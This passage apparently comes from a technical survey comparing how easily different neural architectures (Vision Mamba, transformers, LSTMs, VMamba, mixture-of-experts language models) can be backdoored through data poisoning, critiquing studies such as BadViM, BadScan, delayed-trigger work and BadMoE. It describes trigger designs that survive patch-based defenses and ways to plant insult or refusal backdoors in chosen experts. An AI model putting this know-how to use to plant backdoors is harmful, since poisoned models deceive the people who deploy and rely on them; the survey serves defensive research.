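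ResNet18 has no state space part, yet it was the easiest to poison on both small datasets, which suggests that this part is not the main source of vulnerability. The gap between Vim and MambaOut also reversed in some cases. On GTSRB, the corner patch worked on 60.43 percent of images in MambaOut and 48.49 percent in Vim. Changing only the size of Vim, from 7 million to 26 million parameters, lowered the corner patch's success rate on ImageNet from 99.16 to 82.35 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the gap between Vim and MambaOut, even though both versions of Vim have the state space part.

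Lee and colleagues do not report how much their three runs varied. An average of 35 percent could come from three similar runs, or from one run in which the backdoor worked and two in which it mostly failed. In the second case, MambaOut would give a defender no protection whenever the attack worked.

A cleaner way to test a component is to replace only that component. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) did this for attention in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*. They replaced the attention layers of a small vision transformer with fixed layers that mix patches the same way for every image, and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet. The replacement lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 50.86 to 37.40 percent, and each attack's rate fell. They suggest that attention lets a few patches, such as those with the trigger,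 dominate the result, which is harder when the mixing weights are fixed.

That experiment is better evidence that the way a network mixes its tokens can affect its vulnerability to poisoning, although it did not test state space models. It has two weaknesses. First, the version without attention was also 5.5 points less accurate on clean images, so it may have been a worse learner in general. Second, the researchers used the poisoned images (600, or 0.05 percent of the data) to train only the last layer of each network. The other layers had learned from clean images and stayed fixed, so the result shows how visible a trigger is in features learned without it. A network that trains all its layers on poisoned data can develop new features for the trigger, which might shrink the difference between the two versions.

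### Disturbing the patches

Vim, DeiT and other vision transformers divide an image into patches, and some defenses make use of this. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) proposed PatchDrop, which removes randomly selected patches, and PatchShuffle, which rearranges them. Their detector applies these changes to an input several times and counts how often the prediction changes, because this frequency differs between images with a trigger and ordinary ones. The defender needs clean sample images and the ability to run the model, but no knowledge of the trigger.

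In vision transformers, dropping image patches sharply reduced the success of small local triggers, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly, even with almost half the image gone. When the patches were shuffled instead, clean accuracy collapsed, but triggers spread over the whole image still worked. Convolutional networks showed neither pattern clearly. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar contrast with a defense that covers the region of the image that most influenced the prediction. This defense cut the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 16.4 percent in a vision transformer, but in the convolutional ResNet50 the rate rose from 34.8 to 37.2 percent.

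Lee and colleagues tried PatchDrop and PatchShuffle on Vim, apparently applying them to the images before training. Dropping a fifth of the patches reduced the success rate of the corner patch from 99.16 to 38.79 percent and that of the blended picture from 86.41 to 36.56 percent, without reducing clean accuracy. Shuffling reduced the success rates less, to 80.77 percent for the corner patch and 47.67 percent for the blended picture, and lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

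Vim thus responds to shuffling differently from the vision transformers, in which triggers spread over the whole image survived almost intact. The two studies used different whole-image triggers and may have applied the defense at different stages, so the contrast is only suggestive. A defender who moves from a transformer to a state space model should still retest a shuffling-based detector before relying on it.

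### A trigger in every patch

PatchDrop and PatchShuffle work by damaging the trigger, so Lee and colleagues next tested a trigger that repeats in every patch. In Vim, its success rate was still 94.06 percent after PatchDrop and 93.14 percent after PatchShuffle. They then used this trigger to poison all four models on ImageNet. It succeeded on 99.24 percent of images in ResNet18, 99.37 percent in DeiT, 97.89 percent in Vim and 98.32 percent in MambaOut.

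This result matters more for the question of architecture than the 64-point gap with the corner patch. Both experiments used the same datasets, models and attacker access. Only the trigger changed, and the gap between Vim and MambaOut disappeared. MambaOut must therefore be able to learn a rule that connects a trigger with a target class. Its resistance was specific to the corner patch, perhaps because its convolutions or its training made it less sensitive to a small mark in a corner.

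Because the attacker chooses the trigger, a defender needs to know how well the best available one works. An average over a fixed list of attacks is a poor measure of a model's safety. On CIFAR-10, the most successful attack on each model had a success rate of 100 percent on ResNet18, 99.76 percent on both DeiT and Vim, and 97.59 percent on MambaOut. The models are almost level by this measure, although their averages across attacks range from 43 to 92 percent. An attacker would not need to know which architecture the victim uses, because the blended picture alone succeeded on more than 93 percent of images in all four models on both small datasets. In *BadPatches*, te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) found that repeating a trigger in every patch also raises success rates in vision models with a mixture of experts.

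Despite the near-perfect scores, the models may differ in how much poison an attack requires. A poisoning rate of 2 percent on ImageNet means about 25,600 altered images, perhaps far more than were necessary for any of the models. Lee and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.3 percent, or about 3,800 images. At that rate, the corner patch succeeded only 40.22 percent of the time in Vim, compared with 88.14 percent for the repeated trigger. When they also made the repeated trigger much fainter, the backdoor still worked in Vim but succeeded only 32.35 percent of the time in MambaOut. Architecture, or something that varies with it in this study, may thus affect how much poison or how strong a trigger an attack needs.

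The repeated trigger succeeded on only 70.50 percent of images when tested on the larger version of Vim. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models are more robust. However, they compared only two sizes of one architecture and did not poison larger versions of the other three models, so it is unclear whether larger models would show the same nearly equal vulnerability across architectures as the small ones.

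### Earlier comparisons of image models

Before state space models reached computer vision, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared three convolutional networks in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They fine-tuned the networks in 180 runs with different triggers and target classes. NasNet-Mobile, the smallest of the three, was by far the most resistant on a dataset of flower photographs. On CIFAR-10 it was only slightly more robust than ResNet-50 and about as robust as the full-size NasNet.

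Doan and colleagues tested whether attention makes vision transformers easier to poison and found only small differences between them and convolutional networks. They pretrained two transformers and three convolutional networks on the same large image collection, fine-tuned them on poisoned data and tested a patch trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 96.95 to 98.47 percent of the time, with slightly higher rates on the transformers. The widest gaps came from Vgg11, an old convolutional network that was also much less accurate on one of the datasets. With a trigger that warps the whole image, the attack's success rate exceeded 98 percent for every model on every dataset. These models are better matched than those of Lee and colleagues because they shared the same pretraining, and their results are also much closer together.

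Subramanya and colleagues (2024) found larger differences among seven architectures when they trained only the last layer. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 26 percent in a network without attention or convolutions to about 60 percent in one of the transformers. These lower rates leave more room for differences than the near-perfect rates in Doan and colleagues' study. The ranking was again unstable. When the trigger was a slight warp of the image, attacks succeeded less often on the transformer that was most vulnerable on average than on ResNet50.

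Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, showed most directly that which architecture is more vulnerable depends on the trigger. They fine-tuned DeiT (transformer) and ResNet models for one epoch on ImageNet with a poisoning rate of 10 percent. White-square triggers succeeded on more than 91 percent of images in every model, with rates usually a few points higher in the transformers. A very faint picture blended over the training images succeeded about 95 percent of the time in the ResNets but only 21 percent in the DeiTs. From that trigger alone, transformers would have seemed far safer. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the strength of the blend in training, success in the DeiTs rose to between 91 and 95 percent, which removed most of the difference.

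They also moved a square trigger that had exactly filled one of DeiT's patches so that it lay across several. The attack's success rate dropped from 96.29 to 91.07 percent in the smaller DeiT but rose slightly in ResNet-18, which has no such patches. An architecture can therefore make certain triggers easier to learn, here those that line up with its patches, while still being vulnerable to others.

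### Poisoned text

There is much less evidence from text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how architecture affects a backdoor in four language models. Their attacker controls part of the fine-tuning data. The training set contained 400 harmful requests with a trigger, each answered in full, and 400 without it, each refused. If the attack succeeds, the model refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

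The success rate was 95.2 percent in GPT-2, 89.47 percent in LLaMA2-7B, 89.1 percent in Mistral-7B and 85.7 percent in TinyLlama. Makhlouf and colleagues attribute much of this variation to architectural design. But all four models are dense transformers. They differ in the details of their layers, but also greatly in size and training text. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers routinely trained such models to refuse harmful requests, and it had far less training text than the others. Any of these factors could affect how readily a model learns to refuse or comply.

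Architecture alone doesn't explain the differences in success rate. TinyLlama and LLaMA2-7B have closely related designs, yet their rates differ by almost four points, out of a total spread of 9.5. Size doesn't explain the order either. LLaMA2-7B has a higher rate than the smaller TinyLlama, but GPT-2, which is also much smaller than LLaMA2-7B, has the highest rate.

The order also depends on how one scores the attack. Makhlouf and colleagues count any answer other than a refusal as a success. They define clean accuracy as the percentage of trigger-free harmful requests that the model refuses, so 100 minus clean accuracy is the rate at which the model complies without the trigger.

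| | Complies with the trigger (%) | Complies without it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2 | 21.1 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 89.5 | 15.8 | 73.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.1 | 21.1 | 68.0 |
| TinyLlama | 85.7 | 1.3 | 84.4 |

By the last column, TinyLlama has the strongest backdoor instead of the weakest. The study gives no error bars for this experiment. If the test set held 100 requests, a success rate of 90 percent would have a standard error of 3 points, and the order of the middle two models would be meaningless. The experiment does show that 400 poisoned examples plant a working backdoor in each of these transformers.

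*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compares an LSTM classifier, an older kind of recurrent model, with two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. On one dataset, the attack had a success rate of 100 percent against all three models at poisoning rates of 3 percent or higher. On the other, a collection of sentences labeled by sentiment, the success rate reached 100 percent against BERT and RoBERTa at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, but stayed at zero against the LSTM even at 15 percent.

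If a backdoor takes hold completely in an LSTM on one dataset and not at all on another, the failure is unlikely to reflect a fixed limit of recurrent networks. BERT and RoBERTa also start with an advantage unrelated to attention, because their developers pretrained them on large amounts of text. A pretrained model already represents most phrases and may need few examples to attach a new meaning to one of them. An LSTM trained only on the classification data has to learn those representations first. To separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, a researcher would have to pretrain the LSTM on the same text or train the transformers from scratch.

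No published study appears to train a recurrent language model in use today, such as Mamba, xLSTM or RWKV, and a similar transformer on the same poisoned text. The closest work on Mamba, by Le Mercier and colleagues, gives hostile inputs to trained models but does not poison their training data. No study appears to compare a mixture-of-experts language model with a matched dense model under the same poisoning either. Claims that one of these designs is easier to poison with text therefore rest on theory, image experiments or attacks on a single architecture.

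### Changing size and nothing else

The experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, is an example of a controlled comparison of language models, although it varies scale rather than architecture. They trained each of the four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Combining these with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents gave 24 set-ups, and they ran each with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

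With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 200 in every model, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An increase of 50 already indicates clear damage. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in every model, after similar numbers of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

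Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes, small differences in parameter count between a Mamba model and a transformer are less likely to decide the outcome of a comparison. The number could still vary with architecture. For example, a model that stores the trigger poorly might need 1,000 documents, while one with an expert that receives mostly trigger tokens might need 50.

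The finding also suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor is a better measure than the success rate at a single poisoning rate. A researcher could train each architecture with, for example, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 poisoned documents and record the smallest number that produces the backdoor. This could show differences between architectures even when they all score near 100 percent at a single rate, as with the repeated image trigger.

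### What a fair comparison needs

The models should see the same poisoned examples, in the same number and proportion. Schwarzschild and colleagues reject the poisoning rate as a basis for comparing studies. The examples should also appear in the same order. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each training batch, the model needed more poisoned samples overall to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it depends on the number of successive updates on poisoned data.

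Training settings are harder to match, because a learning rate that suits a transformer may be poor for Mamba. Identical settings can put one architecture at a disadvantage, while separate settings cause the same problem as with Vim and MambaOut. A reasonable compromise is to tune each model on clean data until the clean accuracies are close, and then add the poison. Repeating the experiment with a second set of settings would show whether the ranking depends on them. All the models should start from scratch or from pretraining on the same text, and the whole network should be trained on the poisoned data unless the study is about training the last layer.

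These experiments need several triggers, including at least one that suits each architecture. In text, an obvious variable is the distance between the trigger and the affected output, since a recurrent model's hidden state can lose information that attention can still access. If a recurrent model and a transformer learned a nearby trigger equally well, but only the transformer learned a trigger thousands of tokens away, memory would be the likely reason. A study that used only short prompts would miss that difference. The results should include each model's most successful trigger as well as the average across triggers.

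Mixtures of experts are difficult to compare with dense models because a dense model can match either their computation per token or their capacity to store information, but not both. For Mixtral, matching the computation would require a dense model with 13 billion parameters, and matching the capacity would require one with 47 billion. If Mixtral were easier to poison than both, its routing would be a plausible cause. For hybrids, the natural experiment is to vary the share of attention layers and keep the rest of the design constant.

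Each set-up also needs several random seeds, with the result for each seed reported, because backdoors often either take hold fully or fail. Each also needs an unpoisoned model of the same kind as a baseline.

These experiments don't require a very large model. Souly and colleagues measured the effect in a model with only 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens. A university group could train a transformer, a Mamba model and a mixture of experts side by side at that scale.

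## Attacks demonstrated on recurrent and state space models

So far, the evidence on backdoors in recurrent models comes mainly from attacks that each target a single architecture. The oldest of these targeted LSTMs, several years before Mamba existed.

### Backdoors in LSTM networks

Early research on backdoors dealt mostly with image classifiers. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) poisoned an LSTM that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker has access to a small amount of the training data and knows nothing about the model's structure or training. The trigger is a sentence inserted into a review. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time and had little effect on how the model classified reviews without the trigger.

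An LSTM can therefore learn a backdoor from poisoned data alone. The full-sentence trigger may partly explain why this attack worked when the one in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* failed against an LSTM on one dataset. A full sentence changes the hidden state at every word, which could make it easier to learn than a shorter trigger.

The word-by-word updates also help defenders, who can measure how much each word changes the network's internal values. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) uses these changes to find likely trigger words and removes the training examples that contain them. The method needs no trusted clean dataset, but the defender must have the training data.

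A brief trigger can affect many of an agent's later actions, because an agent acts at every step rather than answering once, as a review classifier does. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) demonstrates this with agents that have to cross a 17-by-17 grid without falling into any of its 30 holes. Each agent is a small LSTM with two layers of 64 and 32 units. The attacker controls the training and teaches one network two policies, a normal one and a hidden one that takes over after the trigger appears.

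The LSTM's gates make this possible. Suppose the trigger writes the value 1 into one component of the memory, and the forget gate for that component then stays at 0.999. An agent that moves one square at a time needs at least 32 moves to get from one corner of the grid to the opposite one. After 32 moves, 97 percent of the value remains, so the network can still act on a trigger that is no longer visible.

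The backdoor was imprecise. Patterns other than the trigger sometimes activated the hidden policy, mostly in environments quite unlike those used in training. On small grids, the agent sometimes responded poorly to the real trigger, possibly because the LSTM's memory had not yet settled when the trigger appeared. The researchers suspect that the LSTM's input and forget gates also cause the unintended activations. Such activations are useful to defenders because testing the agent in unusual environments might expose the hidden policy even if nobody knows the trigger.

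### Is VMamba harder to poison?

The first studies of attacks on state space models came from computer vision, and one suggested that these models resist backdoors. In *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*, Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025) tested VMamba, a Mamba-based classifier that scans image patches horizontally and vertically. They compared it with ResNets, a vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-mixer, which combines patches through fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found VMamba the least susceptible.

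Nagaonkar and colleagues then designed two stronger attacks, which hide the trigger by factoring an image's pixel values into two matrices (a QR decomposition) and slightly altering the result. One attack swaps rows and columns, and swapping more of them makes the trigger stronger. In the main ImageNet test, the attacker wants the model to label warplanes as speedboats. A second test adds computers and bedrooms as source classes. They also tried the attack on recordings of everyday sounds and on two other Mamba-based models. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

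| | ImageNet, warplanes, 100 rows and columns | ImageNet, warplanes, 150 rows and columns | ImageNet, three source classes | Sounds, simple patch trigger | Sounds, swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.8 | 96.2 | 78 | 61.2 | 90 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 95 |
| ViT | 54 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 87.1 | 92 |
| MLP-mixer | 40 | 80.8 | 60 | 94.5 | 96 |
| VMamba | 49.2 | 40 | 58 | 70 | 96 |
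| Mamba in Mamba | not tested | not tested | 78 | 28.5 | 93 |
| Efficient Mamba | not tested | not tested | 76.2 | 71 | 95 |

VMamba has the lowest attack success rate in two of the three ImageNet columns. But the other two Mamba-based models were easier to attack than the transformer in the test with three source classes, so state space layers don't explain VMamba's result. On sounds, the swap attack worked at least 90 percent of the time on every model, and VMamba tied for the highest rate. Like the repeated trigger on images, this well-chosen attack removed almost all of the difference between architectures.

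The low figures for VMamba may also come from a problem in training. When the attack swapped 150 rows and columns instead of 100, its success rate rose by at least 12 points in every other model in that test but fell by 9 in VMamba. A stronger trigger should be easier to learn, so the fall suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. Training on the poisoned images also lowered VMamba's accuracy by 12 to 14 points, which an owner would probably notice, whereas ResNet-18 lost at most two. Whatever caused VMamba's loss of accuracy may also have made it learn the backdoor less well.

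The supplementary tables with these results don't give a poisoning rate, so it is unclear whether VMamba needed more poisoned data than the other models or would have resisted any amount.

### An attack designed for Vision Mamba

In *BadViM*, Wu and Zhang (2025) accept that state space models resist ordinary triggers and attribute this resistance to forgetting. They say that a patch in one part of the image changes the hidden state, but the change fades with later updates. They argue that the same design creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can control the hidden state controls the prediction. A state space model compresses everything it has read into that one state, while attention spreads information over many interactions between patches.

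Their attack has two parts. One is a faint pattern that covers the whole image, made from the spatial frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. Because every patch contains some of the pattern, the hidden state receives it again at each step. Suppose each step keeps 90 percent of the old state. A single patch read 50 steps ago then has only 0.5 percent of its original effect. If every patch adds the same small amount d, the total builds up toward

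d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

The other part is a change to the training objective. In their notation, g(x) is the final hidden state for an image x, and hₜ is the average of that state over clean images of the target class. For each triggered image xₚ, the attacker adds a penalty of

λ‖g(xₚ) − hₜ‖²

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. It pushes the model to represent triggered images internally as typical members of the target class, in addition to giving them the wrong label.

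This attack requires control over the whole training process, including the objective and the model's internal values. Someone who publishes a pretrained model has that control, unlike someone who only contributes images, so screening training data does not protect a victim.

Wu and Zhang tested the attack at a poisoning rate of 10 percent on Vim, VMamba, ResNet-18 and MambaOut, which resembles Vim without the state space part. The attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

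| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.98 | 99.75 |
| Vim | 99.79 | 99.94 |
| VMamba | 99.54 | 99.97 |
| MambaOut | 98.03 | 98.89 |

The attack also withstood three defenses on ImageNet. Its success rate was 99.12 percent after PatchDrop removed parts of the image, 99.85 percent after PatchShuffle rearranged them and 98.54 percent after JPEG compression. All three are meant to damage the trigger in the input, which is difficult when the trigger covers the whole image. None of them checks the model for a backdoor or trains it further on clean images.

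The comparisons with earlier attacks are weaker than they appear. The table gives the same success rates that Lee and colleagues reported for their repeated trigger, but they had used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a lower poisoning rate and an attacker who could only alter data. It lists a success rate of 68.8 percent on ResNet-18 for the attack by Nagaonkar and colleagues, although a stronger version had reached 96.2 percent on that model. The new attack works very well, but these figures don't show how much better it is than the older ones.

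### Does a central hidden state make a model fragile?

The success rates in the table count against the explanation that a central hidden state made the attack so effective, because models without one were not clearly harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded most often against ResNet-18, which has no hidden state. It also worked at least 98 percent of the time on MambaOut, which has no state space component.

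Wu and Zhang tested no transformer, so their experiments don't compare a hidden state with attention. They also didn't test the trigger without the penalty on the hidden state, or the penalty with an ordinary trigger. The penalty may have contributed very little, because Lee and colleagues' repeated trigger reached 97.89 percent on Vim by altering only the training data, which left about two points to gain.

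The argument also treats the hidden state as a single vector, but Vim has many hidden states, because each of its Mamba layers maintains one in each reading direction. Wu and Zhang instead align the final summary of the image, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. Image classifiers in general have this bottleneck. ResNet-18 and vision transformers, for example, also reduce an image to one final vector before they predict a class, so an attacker could apply the same penalty to them.

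These models do not always forget local triggers the way Wu and Zhang describe. The corner patch that Lee and colleagues used worked on almost every ImageNet image in Vim.

Their theory could be tested by training a Vim and a transformer of similar size, each with and without the penalty, using a trigger built for each model. The poisoning rate would have to be low enough that the attack doesn't already succeed almost every time without the penalty. If the penalty raised success much more in Vim than in the transformer, that would be evidence that a hidden state is easier to control. The published results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that any of these networks can easily learn a pattern spread over the whole image.

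### A backdoor in the scanning code

Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *BadScan*, first tried ordinary poisoning attacks at a poison ratio of 0.33 on VMamba, ViT, ResNet and MLP-mixer, and judged visual state space models to be generally robust. They then attacked VMamba by modifying the program that runs it. The altered code checks each image for a nearly invisible mark. If it finds one, it replaces the normal scan of the image's patches with different scanning patterns, which disrupts the computation and leads to a wrong answer, though the attacker doesn't choose which one.

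Like the architectural backdoors of Bober-Irizar and colleagues, this backdoor survives retraining from scratch because it is in the code. This persistence does not extend to data poisoning, because a rule learned from poisoned examples is stored in the model's parameters, which retraining from scratch on clean data would discard.

Because the attack has no target class, Deshmukh and colleagues measure it by the model's accuracy on triggered images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Wu and Zhang list its attack success rates as 8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 6 percent on ImageNet, and describe it as less effective than their own attack. These numbers are probably accuracies on triggered images. If so, the attack caused errors on 92 and 94 percent of those images and was far stronger than Wu and Zhang describe. An accuracy of 8 percent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, would be slightly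 worse than random guessing.

An attacker could hide a similar check in the code of a transformer or a convolutional network, so the result isn't evidence that VMamba is more vulnerable than other designs. Users of any of these models can defend against the attack by comparing the code with the official release, or by loading only the weights into a trusted copy of the code.

### Triggers that act after a long delay

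The LSTM agents carried a trigger over a few dozen steps, but Parmar proposes that state space models could carry one over thousands. In one scenario, a hospital uses a Mamba-based model to predict whether intensive-care patients will deteriorate, from measurements taken every minute over 72 hours (4,320 steps). A certain sequence of ten plausible readings would leave a trace in the hidden state, and at least 1,000 steps later the model would report that a patient in critical condition is stable.

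According to Parmar, older recurrent networks can't do this, because LSTM forget gates erode a trigger exponentially, while Mamba can hold it almost unchanged for 50,000 steps. The equations don't support such a sharp contrast. An LSTM's forget gate is a sigmoid, and training can push its output very close to 1. With an input of 10, the gate is about 0.99995, and about 80 percent of the trigger's trace remains after 5,000 steps. Mamba's factor, exp(−Δ), also approaches 1 when the step size is small. Either network could hold a trigger for a long time if it learned the right values. Experiments are needed to determine which learns them more readily from poisoned data.

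Parmar marks every result as pending and offers predictions in place of such an experiment. At a delay of 50,000 steps, the backdoor should activate more than 60 percent of the time in Mamba, less than 15 percent in an LSTM and less than 10 percent in a transformer. The planned test would fine-tune a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and GPT-2 Small, a transformer, on Wikipedia text with a poisoning rate of 2 percent, and measure activation at delays of 100 to 50,000 tokens.

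Even when completed, the test will need a transformer other than GPT-2, which can process only 1,024 tokens at once. At delays of 10,000 or 50,000 tokens, the trigger would lie outside GPT-2's input, so the model would fail to respond because of that limit, not because of any decay in attention. A fair comparison would use a transformer trained on texts at least as long as the longest delay.

Parmar's completed experiments tested other attacks. They used a small model without Mamba's selective update and altered the inputs of trained models instead of planting a backdoor. In one experiment, input changes chosen using the model's gradients altered the output up to 156 times as much as random changes of the same size. This shows that the output can be sensitive to chosen inputs, but a delayed backdoor also requires the model to learn a response to a trigger and keep the information until it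 is time to act. Two pilot tests aimed at Mamba's memory and selective update found no effect, which Parmar attributes to the model's lack of a selective update.

"Delay" can also mean two things. In the simpler case, the trigger comes early and the model uses it when a relevant question arrives much later. This requires only memory, and a transformer can do it by attending to the trigger. In the experiment Parmar plans, the behavior has to begin a set number of steps after the trigger, which also requires some kind of clock. A decaying trace of the trigger could serve as one if the model acted when the trace fell below a certain level. In Mamba, however, the rate of decay depends on the text, so the delay would vary between inputs. The delay would be more consistent in a model with fixed decay, such as S4.

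Parmar also predicts that detectors that examine the hidden state right after the trigger will miss such a backdoor, because the change is small at first and takes effect only later. Within a single Mamba layer, however, the trigger's trace is more likely to be largest just after the trigger, because each later step multiplies it by a factor below 1. A detector could still miss the trace among larger changes, and later layers could amplify it, but waiting would not make the original trace easier to see. Parmar recommends starting each session with a fresh hidden state, which would remove any trace of a trigger from an earlier session.

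Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor with a working delay, but in BERT, a transformer. Their attacker has full access to the model file and adds a small module that counts inputs containing the trigger. For the first 500 such inputs, the module suppresses the backdoor almost completely. After that, it shifts the model's scores toward the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. On four text classification datasets with a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the attack succeeded 98.7 to 100 percent of the time after the delay. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger was within one point of an unmodified model's.

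The added module produces nearly all of the attack's effect. In a task with two classes, it raises the score of the chosen answer by 100 and lowers the other by 100, which shifts the difference between them by 200. The model's own scores usually lie between −10 and 10, so they usually differ by 20 at most. The attack is therefore almost certain to succeed once activated, whatever BERT has learned from the poisoned data. The delay comes entirely from the counter, because BERT processes each input separately and has no memory of earlier ones.

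Four standard defenses barely affected the attack, lowering its success rate on one dataset from 99.2 percent to between 96.9 and 97.9 percent. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that someone could find the module by inspecting the model's structure by hand. Loading the weights into a trusted copy of BERT's code would also remove the module, just as it would remove the altered scanning code. The researchers argue that a delay would let attackers use everyday words as triggers, since the model would behave normally through hundreds of occurrences, but their experiments used only rare character strings.

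A state space model could in principle count triggers without an added module. Take the simplified update from Gu and Dao, and suppose that each trigger moves one component of the state toward 1 by a share g of the remaining distance, while all other tokens leave it unchanged. After n triggers, the component has the value

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

With g = 0.002, the component reaches 0.63 after 500 triggers, and the model could change its behavior at that level. But the 500th trigger adds only 0.0007, so the count would be sensitive to small errors. The count would also be lost whenever the operator started a new hidden state or later text overwrote the component, as hidden state poisoning attacks do on purpose. A model that can represent such a counter would not necessarily learn one from poisoned text. Neither Parmar nor Ding and colleagues show a selective state space language model learning a delayed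 trigger.

### What a successful attack establishes

Dai and Chen showed that LSTMs are not immune to attackers who control only the training data. Developers who train LSTMs on text from strangers therefore have the same reason to screen it as developers who train transformers. Wu and Zhang showed that VMamba, on which attack success rates had been as low as 40 percent, is not immune to attackers who control the whole training process. VMamba may still be harder to poison for someone who controls only the data.

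A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. MambaOut resisted the corner patch but not the repeated trigger, and VMamba, where success rates were low, may likewise be vulnerable to a different trigger. Researchers have also spent far more time attacking transformers and convolutional networks than state space models, so an attack taken from that older work may fail on Mamba only because nobody has adapted it.

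A high attack success rate on a state space model doesn't show that it is more vulnerable than a transformer, because researchers usually adjust a new attack until it works on the model they have chosen. A fair comparison would require similar effort in attacking each architecture. Without that, studies of closely related models have reached opposite conclusions. Nagaonkar and colleagues found VMamba the least susceptible of four architectures, while Lee and colleagues concluded that the state space part makes a model more susceptible.

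The case that state space language models can learn sleeper behavior rests partly on inference. The successful attacks on state space models described here all made a classifier mislabel an image or a sound. A language model with sleeper behavior has to do more than this, because it must detect the trigger in a prompt and then produce a long, coherent text of a different kind. The result on spare capacity makes it very likely that a large Mamba model could learn to do this, and Dai and Chen's LSTM learned a simpler rule of the same type when 1 percent of its training data was poisoned.

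## Attacks designed for mixtures of experts

Researchers have already planted backdoors in mixture-of-experts language models that write full answers, but not yet in state space models that do so. In BadMoE, the most detailed study, Wang and colleagues attacked three openly released models: Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. DeepSeek-MoE uses six of 64 experts for each token and also sends every token through shared experts.

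### A backdoor in two experts

In the BadMoE attack, the attacker has the model's weights and first runs 200 clean examples of one task through the model, recording how often the router selects each expert in a chosen layer. The attacker then chooses two of the least-used experts to hold the backdoor and picks a two-token trigger that the unmodified router already sends to them. Next, the attacker fine-tunes only those two experts and the attention layers on data for the task, with the trigger and a false answer in 1 percent of the examples. Because the router is unchanged, the published model runs on ordinary code.

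Wang and colleagues tried this on six tasks. In four, the model classifies text, and the trigger is meant to produce a fixed answer, such as "positive" for any film review. In the other two, the model writes a reply, and the trigger is meant to make it insult the user or refuse a harmless request. The table gives the success rates of BadMoE and of an attack that uses an ordinary fixed phrase as its trigger, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

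| | Mixtral, BadMoE | Mixtral, fixed phrase | OLMoE, BadMoE | OLMoE, fixed phrase | DeepSeek-MoE, BadMoE | DeepSeek-MoE, fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Long film reviews | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| News topics | 99.6 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.1 |
| Emotions in tweets | 61.6 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 53.4 | 92.6 | 85.9 |
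| Insults | 97.8 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 90.8 |
| Refusals | 99.7 | 90.2 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.5 |

BadMoE had little visible effect on inputs without the trigger. On the classification tasks, the poisoned models' accuracy on such inputs was at most 0.7 points below that of models with the same fine-tuning and no poison. On 2,464 texts without the trigger, including computer code and long documents, the altered Mixtral and OLMoE never produced the insult, and DeepSeek-MoE produced it once.

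### How much does routing add?

The fixed phrase, which was chosen without regard to the router, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and BadMoE did so on 16. Across all 18, the fixed phrase averaged 91.4 percent and BadMoE averaged 95.7 percent. The gap was widest on tweets in OLMoE, where the success rates of both attacks varied by around 20 points between runs. Wang and colleagues do not claim that any of these differences are statistically significant.

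In this comparison, the fixed-phrase attack still trained the same two little-used experts as BadMoE. In a further experiment on the insult task, Wang and colleagues tested each kind of trigger while training either the two chosen experts or all of them. An ordinary trigger with all experts trained succeeded 98.0 percent of the time in Mixtral and 100.0 percent in OLMoE, compared with 97.8 and 99.5 percent for BadMoE's trigger with only the two chosen experts trained. The ordinary version resembles a developer fine-tuning a mixture of experts on data that a stranger has poisoned, so an attacker who controls only the data can probably succeed without knowing anything about the router.

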